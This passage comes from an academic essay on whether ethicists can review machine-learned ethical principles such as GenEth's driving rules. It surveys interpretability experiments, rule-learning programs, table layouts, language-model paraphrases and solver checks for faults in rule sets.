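People may also catch a system's mistakes one at a time, while using it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a readable model makes this easier. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. One experiment scaled the prices down to typical American levels. Everyone saw the same prediction for each flat. In the first three experiments, participants differed in whether they could see the formula behind the prediction and whether their model used two features of the flat or eight. The two-feature formula included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

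People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's price, so they understood it best by the usual simulation measure. The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see a formula corrected this price less than those who could not.

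The effect was weaker for a less peculiar flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two groups moved away from the model's price by similar amounts, but those who saw the formula ended up further from the actual sale price. People without a model did better on this flat than people with one.

In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned for participants who got no warning, but almost disappeared for those who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked what was odd about the flat. Their results are consistent with this, but they also suspect that participants' earlier guesses pulled their final estimates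 up or down, and the third experiment changed those guesses too.

The participants were laypeople estimating prices with a weighted sum, so they are only loosely comparable to ethicists reading clauses. They are more like a nurse who supervises an eldercare robot and sees on a screen which clause led to each action. If the screen shows "honour commitments ≥ 1", the nurse can confirm that the robot's reminder honours a commitment, but may fail to notice that the patient has not moved for an hour. A nurse who sees only the reminder, without the clause, might be more likely to look at the patient.

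### Rules that contradict what experts know

Experts object to some kinds of bad rule. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) used a rule-learning program to detect early dementia from patients' answers to standard memory tests. Some of the rules treated mistakes as signs of health. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

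Pazzani and colleagues then stopped the program from using any answer in the wrong direction. The new rules were just as accurate (90.7 percent against 90.6). Two neurologists read 32 lists of rules, half of them learned with this restriction, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one. A neurologist who had worked on the project gave the unrestricted lists an average of 3.25 and the restricted ones 5.56. A neurologist with no connection to the project gave them averages of 0.25 and 2.38.

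An average rating of 0.25 out of 10 is close to outright refusal. The ratings also correlated more strongly with the number of contradictions in a list (0.43 for one neurologist and 0.62 for the other) than with its length, measured in clauses or conditions (all below 0.3). *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), a later study by Pazzani and colleagues, added a second medical problem and again found that experts were more willing on average to use the rules that fitted medical knowledge.

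The 1997 experiment is the best evidence that reviewers who know a subject will object to a rule that gets it wrong, but it included only two neurologists. They gave ratings and were not asked to point to the faulty condition. Their objections also had little to do with accuracy, since the lists they disliked classified patients as accurately as the others did. An ethicist might similarly reject a sound clause because it looked strange.

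Researchers still use experts' knowledge in this way. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) deals with models of prostate cancer outcomes. These models can predict better survival at a later stage of the disease, all else being equal. The researchers surveyed clinical knowledge and built it into the model as constraints.

GenEth's format prevents most contradictions of this type. Every condition sets a minimum, so doing better on a duty can never count against an action. The remaining risk is that GenEth gets the direction of a duty wrong. Anderson and Anderson explain that the program infers a duty to maximise a feature when that feature is present in the preferred action. If harm first came up in a case where the right action did some harm, GenEth could apparently infer a duty to maximise harm. An ethicist would very likely notice this, because the program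 displays the duties for confirmation when the ethicist enters a case.

The fault in clause 1 is harder to see because it is a missing condition, and nothing in the printed clause contradicts what an ethicist knows about driving. The neurologists were reacting to printed conditions that counted toward the wrong conclusion, so their ratings don't show that they would have overlooked a missing condition.

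### Expertise, confidence and training

Familiarity with logic seems to help reviewers less than the neurologists' knowledge of dementia did. In the 2023 robot experiment, people who were more familiar with formal methods got somewhat higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.28. In the 2024 experiment, familiarity had no significant effect, but only seven participants rated theirs above the middle of the scale, so there were too few experts to settle the question.

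Familiarity was more clearly related to confidence. In Siu and colleagues' study, participants who knew formal methods were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the correlation was stronger for the questions they got wrong. Deferring to the most confident member would therefore be a poor way for a review board to decide.

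Earlier studies of trained readers support the same conclusion. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others on computer scientists who had learned Z, another specification language. These readers tended to rely on everyday reasoning when the specifications referred to real things. Reviewers may do the same with ethical clauses, all of which refer to real things. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In one study, students on a specification course correctly answered 89 percent of questions about the meaning of symbols, 79 percent about logical implications and 63 percent about incomplete operations.

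Trained people do much better when they check one example instead of all possible ones. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that most were correct, but that participants had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula. In one round of the study, right answers to these did not significantly outnumber wrong ones. People reviewing a principle would probably show the same difference. Most could confirm that clause 4 applies to Case 5, but fewer would find a case where clause 4 applies and shouldn't.

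Both papers on robots suggest that practice in finding where rules fail may be more useful than practice in writing them. They propose recruiting or learning from auditors, lawyers and compliance officers, who look for cases that meet the letter of a requirement but defeat its purpose. Neither experiment tested this.

Ethicists may be better at noticing a wrong rule than the participants in these experiments, because moral philosophers routinely challenge a principle by inventing a case in which it gives an unacceptable answer. They would still need to read the clauses correctly, including the negative thresholds, and the students in Piltaver and colleagues' study of decision trees struggled most when they had to discover something for themselves. An ethicist and someone fluent in logic might do better together than either would alone.

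Telling reviewers when they have misread a rule may at least keep them from giving up. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, 14 participants said they were confused or frustrated, but only one of them was in the group whose routes the program checked. That group also had the fewest people who gave up. A single session was probably too short to show whether such feedback would improve reviewers' judgments over time, since most research finding strong benefits from active learning covers a semester or more.

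### Whether an opaque model would be worse

Defenders of induced rules can reply that reviewers would do even worse with an opaque model, because it gives them nothing to inspect. Anderson and Anderson chose ILP partly for this reason.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide some support for this through their own methods. They needed flats that the model would badly misprice, and they found them by reading the formula. It added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a small flat with three bathrooms was bound to get an absurd price. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. A reviewer can treat clause 1 in the same way. It has only one condition, so the obvious test is an action that is better on lane-keeping and terrible on everything else. If a neural network had the same fault, the reviewer would have no such clue and might have to try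 a great many dilemmas before finding the swerve.

But the researchers were trying to make the model fail. About 1,600 other people saw a formula while working on a different task. They were no better at correcting its worst mistakes than people who saw only the price, and in three of the four experiments they were worse. Participants in the robot experiments had the complete specification and an incentive to find its faults, but they still approved many bad specifications. Being able to inspect a rule clearly helps people who are looking for failures, but it seems to help much less when people read the rule to see whether it makes sense.

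The gap between the two kinds of model is also smaller than it looks when there are few duties. A reviewer can test an opaque model on any combination of duty differentials, just as with a principle, and a program could test either one on all 18,225 combinations in the driving example. The principle's clauses help the reviewer decide which combinations are worth testing.

Readable rules may lead reviewers to think they have checked more than they have. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and more trust. A reviewer who has read five short clauses and found nothing objectionable may sincerely believe they have audited the principle, whereas someone who approves an opaque model knows they have not read its reasons.

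Neither robot experiment included a group that judged the robot by its behaviour without seeing the specification, so the results don't show how much reading the specification helped. Researchers could test this for ethical principles by giving two groups of ethicists the driving principle with its faulty first clause, one as printed clauses and the other as a program that only answered questions about dilemmas. They would then record how many people in each group came up with a dilemma like the swerve, and how long it took them.

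## Ways of keeping a large rule set readable

An ethicist looking for a dilemma like the swerve has only five clauses to examine in the driving principle. Fifty clauses would be much harder to search. A program could help by learning fewer rules, arranging them better on the page, rewriting them in ordinary prose or checking them for faults. Each of these saves the reviewer effort, but the reviewer may then be trusting the program instead of understanding the principle.

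### Learning fewer rules

GenEth keeps adding clauses until they fit every case, however many that takes. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, made brevity part of the goal. Their program starts with a large pool of candidate rules and looks for the subset $R$ that maximises a weighted total of seven scores:

$$
\lambda_1 f_1(R) + \lambda_2 f_2(R) + \dots + \lambda_7 f_7(R)
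$$

The first two scores reward having few rules and few conditions. The next two reward rules that rarely apply to the same person, one for pairs that reach the same conclusion and one for pairs that disagree. The fifth rewards having at least one rule for every possible conclusion. The last two concern accuracy and reward rules that cover few people wrongly and sets that correctly cover as many people as possible. The weights, written λ, set the trade-off between accuracy and brevity.

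The researchers tested the program on the records of 150,743 patients, each with one of six diseases. The accuracy score in the table runs from 50 for guessing to 100 for perfect prediction.

| Method | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Patients no rule covers | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven scores | 12 | 3.2 | 13% | 61.2 |
| Without the two scores for brevity | 14 | 6.9 | 13% | 63.6 |
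| CN2, an older program that ignores brevity | 38 | 9.8 | 14% | 64.8 |

Short rules therefore had a modest drawback. The fifth score mattered for rare diseases. Without it, the program produced no rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. A program that induces ethical rules would need something similar, because the rarest dilemmas may be the most serious.

The two scores for overlap would need more adaptation. GenEth's clauses all have the same conclusion, so two clauses that favour the same action never conflict. Only overlaps that produce ties are harmful. A program could penalise those overlaps, although some dilemmas really are ties.

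Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested readers by giving 47 students on a data-mining course either a decision set of 12 rules or a decision list of 11. A decision list joins its rules with "else if", so each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. They also described in their own words which patients would receive each of two diagnoses.

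| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

The two models were almost the same size, so the experiment shows the benefit of independent rules rather than fewer rules. This favors GenEth's format, since its clauses are already independent. But the students' most common mistakes with the decision set were describing only one of several rules for a disease and leaving out a condition. A reviewer could easily make the same mistakes with a GenEth principle, where forgetting one clause can turn a clear verdict into a tie.

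### Exceptions and pruning

Another way to reduce the number of rules is to attach exceptions to them. *FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) describes a program that starts with a rule covering everything and adds conditions until the rule covers at most half as many negative examples as positive ones. It then swaps the two groups and learns a rule for the remaining negatives, and this rule becomes an exception to the first. Given suitable examples of birds, the program learns that birds fly unless they are penguins. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. *FOLD-RM* (2022), which describes a related program, explains that a rule with exceptions can cover more examples, and that writing out the exceptions in full would take many more rules.

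FOLD-SE makes two main changes to its predecessor, FOLD-R++. It uses a different formula to choose the next condition, and it discards any rule that covers less than 0.5 percent of the training examples. The table compares both programs with RIPPER, an older rule learner. Rule counts are averages over ten runs.

| Data | Rows | RIPPER: rules (accuracy) | FOLD-R++: rules (accuracy) | FOLD-SE: rules (accuracy) |
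|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 5.4 (76%) | 15.9 (77%) | 4.0 (74%) |
| EEG recordings | 14,980 | 43.4 (55%) | 69.1 (72%) | 5.1 (67%) |
| Income | 32,561 | 41.4 (71%) | 16.8 (84%) | 2.0 (84%) |
| Rain in Australia | 145,460 | 180.1 (63%) | 48.2 (79%) | 2.5 (82%) |
| Average of 19 datasets | – | 23.6 (81%) | 18.1 (88%) | 4.2 (88%) |

FOLD-SE's rule sets stay small however much data there is. The largest, with an average of 9.9 rules, came from a dataset of only 704 rows. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) also found that FOLD-SE produced far fewer rules than FOLD-R++, with almost the same average accuracy on eight datasets. But the table compares datasets about different subjects, so a better test for ethics would track the number of rules learned from a single case library as it grew.

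Wang and Gupta measure explainability by counting rules and conditions, which leaves out much of the work that exceptions create for readers. They print a FOLD-R++ program of nine rules that predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. To apply its second rule, a reader has to check two exceptions, "ab5" and "ab6", and "ab5" has its own exception, "ab4". The reader therefore needs four of the nine rules to apply one, and the labels don't describe the exceptions. This is close to the "else if" structure that most of the students who had to describe a decision list could not follow.

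The same program shows why pruning reduces accuracy so little in ordinary prediction. On the test data, its first two rules covered 5,427 people and the other seven covered three in total, so anyone who wants to predict incomes can delete those seven.

In an ethical library, a clause that covers only one case may exist because an ethicist deliberately entered that case. GenEth turns each case into a positive and a negative example, so a limit of 0.5 percent would remove a clause covering a single case once the library had more than 100 cases. Four of the five driving clauses cover only one case each. If the library grew past 100 cases and clause 4 still covered only Case 5, the limit would remove clause 4, and the principle would no longer prefer either action in Case 5. The car could then fail to intervene when someone was driving far above the speed limit, although the ethicist had already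 settled that question.

GenEth requires a principle to fit every case, which rules out shortening it at the expense of accuracy. I think that is right as a default. A principle with an average accuracy of 88 percent would misjudge twelve of every hundred settled cases, and the average would not show whether those twelve were trivial. But a principle that fits every case also fits the ones that were judged carelessly. Clauses that exist for a single case deserve a second look, so the program could list them for the ethicist to confirm instead of deleting them.

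A short principle could also come with a list of the settled cases it gets wrong, which the car would check before applying the principle. This would preserve every settled verdict, but the corrections would not extend to similar cases. If Case 5 were on the list in place of clause 4, the car would take control when the speed differential was four points, but the principle would not determine whether it should when the differential was three.

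A reviewer can probably understand a pruned principle better than the full one. But unless the program also lists the cases that the pruned principle no longer handles correctly, the reviewer has to trust that they didn't matter.

### Tables, filters and detail in stages

A better layout can make a rule set easier to read while keeping every clause in force. Sabbatini points out that two displays of the same logic can take different amounts of effort to understand. GenEth puts its clauses in separate tabs, so a reader looking at clause 1 can't see clause 3, although the two together produce the tie in the swerve.

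The whole driving principle fits in a small table with one column for each duty. "Any" means that the clause accepts every possible differential.

| Clause | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | ≥ 1 | any | any | any |
| 2 | ≥ 1 | any | any | any | any |
| 3 | any | any | any | any | ≥ 1 |
| 4 | any | any | any | ≥ 1 | ≥ −1 |
| 5 | any | ≥ −1 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −1 |

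The harm column makes it obvious that clauses 1 and 2 put no limit on harm, which the printed clauses don't show. The collision column shows that clause 5 would accept an action far worse on collisions than the alternative.

Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) tested this type of alignment in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*. They recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303. Everyone saw the same 18 rules about the risk of an invented disease. Each rule had up to three conditions, and the rules covered eight minerals in all. One group read the rules as ordinary text. The other three groups saw them in aligned columns, with the values low, medium and high shown as words, coloured blocks or both.

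The participants answered some questions about the outcomes for a given condition, such as which prediction was most common among the rules matching a person with high calcium. Other questions were about the conditions for a given outcome, such as which magnesium level was most common among the rules predicting high risk.

| | Conditions to outcomes | Outcomes to conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with ordinary text | Over 40 seconds | About 40 seconds |
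| Time saved by aligned words | 18 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time saved by aligned blocks | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Time saved by both | 19 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Change in accuracy | 2 to 3 points higher | Between 2 points lower and 1 point higher |

Alignment therefore made participants much faster but hardly improved their accuracy, which was already high. The researchers expected this because they had designed the questions to measure efficiency. They had also replaced the original features, such as age and weight, with minerals after people in a pilot study answered from intuition and barely looked at the rules.

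Participants only had to find and count matching rules, which is easier than a reviewer's task of deciding whether a rule is wrong. Saving time could still help indirectly, since a reviewer who spends half as long looking for the relevant clauses has more time to think of counterexamples. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), which gives a longer account of the experiment, acknowledges that an aligned table takes up more space and can put the conditions of one rule far apart. That shouldn't be a problem with five duties, but it could be with thirty.

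*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) uses a similar grid for longer rule lists. It approximates an opaque model, such as a neural network, with rules. It then draws each rule as a row and each feature as a column, and shows how much of the data supports each rule. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, nine people, six of them graduate students in computer science, answered questions about 20 rules derived from a neural network that predicts diabetes. At least 16 of the 18 answers to each type of question were right.

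This shows that people with a technical background can learn the display quickly. It doesn't show that the grid is better than plain text, because everyone used the grid. The program can draw more than 100 rules, but Ming and colleagues have validated it only on lists of fewer than 60. They have not fully tested it with experts in fields such as medicine.

RuleMatrix also lets users collapse rules that have little support in the data. In an imagined example, a medical student collapses seven of twelve rules about breast cancer and studies the other five. Unlike pruning, collapsing leaves the rules in force, and the student can reopen them. But in an ethical principle, the collapsed clauses would be those that cover unusual dilemmas, so a reviewer who never opened them would be approving them unread. It would be safer to collapse clauses the reviewer has already checked, as long as each one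 reopened whenever a new case changed it.

Showing a large rule set in stages might help reviewers get through all of it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compared short and detailed explanations of the data behind a property recommendation tool, each shown either all at once or in steps. Of the 32 participants, those who saw the detailed explanation in steps wrote the best critiques of the tool, and they reported about as much mental effort as those who saw a short explanation. The detailed explanation did not consistently do better than a short one when it was shown all at once.

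This result is only suggestive, because each version had only about eight participants and the subject was quite different from rules. But critique is much closer to a reviewer's job than counting rules is. For the driving principle, the stages could be the verdict, the clause that applied, the clauses that failed in the opposite direction, and finally the cases behind them. Participants liked the summaries best, even though summaries did not lead to better critiques. Designers who choose a layout by asking reviewers which one they prefer may therefore get one that reviewers find comfortable but learn little from.

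### Prose from language models

GenEth's display already includes each clause in ordinary language. A language model could also describe a principle of fifty clauses in a page of readable prose, but that prose may not mean the same as the clauses.

Anderson and Anderson's informal summary of the driving principle is a useful example, although people wrote it. It leaves out autonomy, so it corresponds roughly to clauses 1 to 4, which produce the same verdict as the full principle in more than 98 percent of the 18,225 combinations. They do better in some of the remaining combinations, because only clause 5 accepts actions that are slightly worse on everything. But in Case 1 they don't rank either action above the other, so a car that followed the summary could take control from a driver who had just moved safely into a clear lane.

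A reviewer who tried a few dilemmas on the summary would probably find nothing wrong with it. Even readers comparing text with rules can miss a difference. For one question in their study, Ming and colleagues asked participants which of four descriptions matched a rule in the grid. Two of the 18 answers were wrong, both because the participant had misread "29 < x" as "x < 29". Three of the nine participants complained that this was an easy mistake to make. They had four descriptions to compare, whereas a reviewer who reads a single paraphrase has nothing to suggest that a sign has changed.

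A program could catch many such errors by having a second language model turn the prose back into clauses and comparing the result with the original on every combination of differentials. For the informal summary, the comparison would flag Case 1. However, the second model may interpret the prose more accurately or charitably than the reviewer would. It might turn "staying in one's lane is important" into "staying in lane ≥ 1", which is what the clause requires but not what most people would take the sentence to mean. The test would then pass a paraphrase that would mislead most readers.

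Faithful prose may not improve understanding either. It didn't make people more accurate in Ai and colleagues' experiment with circuits or in Siu and colleagues' experiment with robot specifications.

Some people need prose explanations, though. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to explain the output of a program that checks rules for robots. Lawyers and ethicists can read the rules but find the program's technical output hard to interpret. They benefit most from the explanations, but they are also the least able to notice errors in them.

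It makes sense to print each clause of a GenEth principle next to the language model's prose explanation, so that reviewers can use the explanation to understand the clause and also check that it is accurate. Reviewers who see only the prose are reviewing the language model's account of the principle rather than the principle itself.

### Searching for faults with a solver

A *solver* is a program that takes a list of logical statements and either finds a situation in which they are all true or proves that none exists. It can check every combination that a principle covers, which no reviewer will do by hand.

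Researchers have developed this approach furthest for SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements for robots. People write these rules by hand instead of having a machine induce them from cases. A typical rule is "when DetectUserFallen then CallEmergencySupport", and rules can have exceptions. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) presents a tool that translates the rules into logic and searches for five types of fault. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalents to these faults in a GenEth principle.

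| Fault | In SLEEC rules | In a GenEth principle |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A rule leads to a conflict whenever it applies | A clause always produces a tie |
| Situational conflict | Rules conflict in some situations | Two actions are each preferable to the other |
| Redundancy | The other rules already imply a rule | A clause accepts nothing that the others don't |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit something that people want to prevent | A harmful action counts as preferable |
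| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent the robot from doing its job | A necessary action never counts as preferable |

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a tool tests rules for redundancy. To test rule 10, the tool uses a solver to search for a situation in which all the other rules hold and rule 10 does not. If none exists, rule 10 is redundant because the other rules already guarantee it. The tool checks for vacuous conflicts first, because any situation that triggers a rule with a vacuous conflict will also produce a conflict. It checks for redundancy last because redundancy is the least serious fault and conflicts affect the result.

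None of the five driving clauses is redundant in this sense. The collision clause is not needed for the six cases in the library, but it is the only clause that favours an action one point better on collisions, two points worse on autonomy and equal on everything else. A solver would therefore keep it, while a program that searched only for the smallest principle fitting the library would delete it. A reviewer who sees a clause labelled "redundant" needs to know which test the program applied.

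Other checks reveal more. For example, an action should never count as preferable if it is worse on at least one duty and better on none. The driving principle breaks this requirement in 79 of the 1,124 combinations where an action is worse in this way, always because of clause 5. In the most extreme case, the principle treats two actions as equal even though one is one point worse on each of lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm, and four points worse on collisions. A designer could run the same check on any principle of this type without needing an ethicist to invent a dilemma.

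Finding the swerve takes some ethical input. A reviewer might state as a concern that an action at least two points worse on harm should never count as preferable. The principle violates this in 4,050 of the 6,075 combinations in which an action is that much worse. Nobody will read 4,050 counterexamples, so the program should look for the simplest ones, in which as few duties as possible differ. There are two:

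- An action is one point better on lane-keeping and two points worse on harm. This is a milder version of the swerve.
- An action is one point better on collisions and two points worse on harm. The car might avoid a hay bale by steering into a pedestrian.

The second counterexample shows that clause 2 has the same fault as clause 1. A reviewer who has seen both counterexamples can easily understand the missing harm conditions and explain the fault to others without mentioning the solver. This seems to me the best use of any tool in this area, because the program does the searching but leaves the ethical judgment to the person.

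However, the reviewer has to decide what the solver checks for. If the reviewer had not thought of harm, the solver would not have checked for it. A result of "no conflicts found" applies only to the checks that somebody ran, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding about the whole principle.

User testing is still limited. In the 2024 work on satisfiability checking, the people who wrote the rules included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and a safety analyst, which is close to the membership of a real review board. They were also co-authors of the paper, so they had more reason than most people to persevere with the tool. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a preliminary study with eight stakeholders, which aimed to assess how effective the tool was and what needed improvement. For each fault, the tool uses the solver's proof to show the user which parts of the rules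 cause it.

A solver cannot settle disagreements about what a rule is for, even when it can prove that the rule is consistent with the others. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) asked academic experts to review SLEEC rules for an assistive care robot. One expert argued that one of the rules reflected a legal requirement and did not promote autonomy. Two others thought it preserved autonomy, and a fourth noted that the rule involved two people and might protect either or both.

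### Reasons that are too long or too short

Reviewers also need reasons for individual verdicts. With a decision tree, they can follow the path from the top of the tree to the verdict, but *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), by Marques-Silva and colleagues, shows that this path can include conditions that have nothing to do with the verdict.

Suppose a car should take control if the driver is drifting or is about to hit somebody. A decision tree might first test whether the driver is drifting and, only if not, whether the driver is about to hit somebody. For a driver who is in lane but about to hit a pedestrian, the path to taking control is "not drifting and about to hit somebody". The first condition is irrelevant, because the car would also take control if the driver were drifting. With ten separate grounds for taking control, the longest such path would have ten conditions, nine of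 them irrelevant.

To test a condition, the method removes it from the path and checks every path that leads to the opposite verdict. If each of those still contradicts something in the shortened path, the condition was unnecessary. In the example, the only path to leaving the driver alone requires that nobody is about to be hit, so "not drifting" can be removed. The running time grows at most with the square of the tree's size, so the method is practical even for large trees. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) examines such redundancy in theory and in practice and gives several methods for computing shorter explanations.

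This supports Anderson and Anderson's preference for clauses over trees. But GenEth's explanations have the opposite fault. They identify the clause that the chosen action satisfied, which explains why that action counts as preferable but not why the alternative doesn't. In Case 2, the drifting driver, the clause is "staying in lane ≥ 1". This alone doesn't justify taking control, because the alternative would tie if it were better on collisions, speed or harm.

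The same removal test can produce a complete reason for a GenEth verdict. A program starts with all five differentials in Case 2 and drops each one that could take any value without changing the verdict. It drops only autonomy, on which the ethicist scored taking control as two points worse. The remaining four give the reason that taking control is strictly better because it is two points better on lane-keeping and equal on collisions, speed and harm. A reviewer who sees this can ask whether a driver's autonomy should make no difference when taking control is two points better on lane-keeping.
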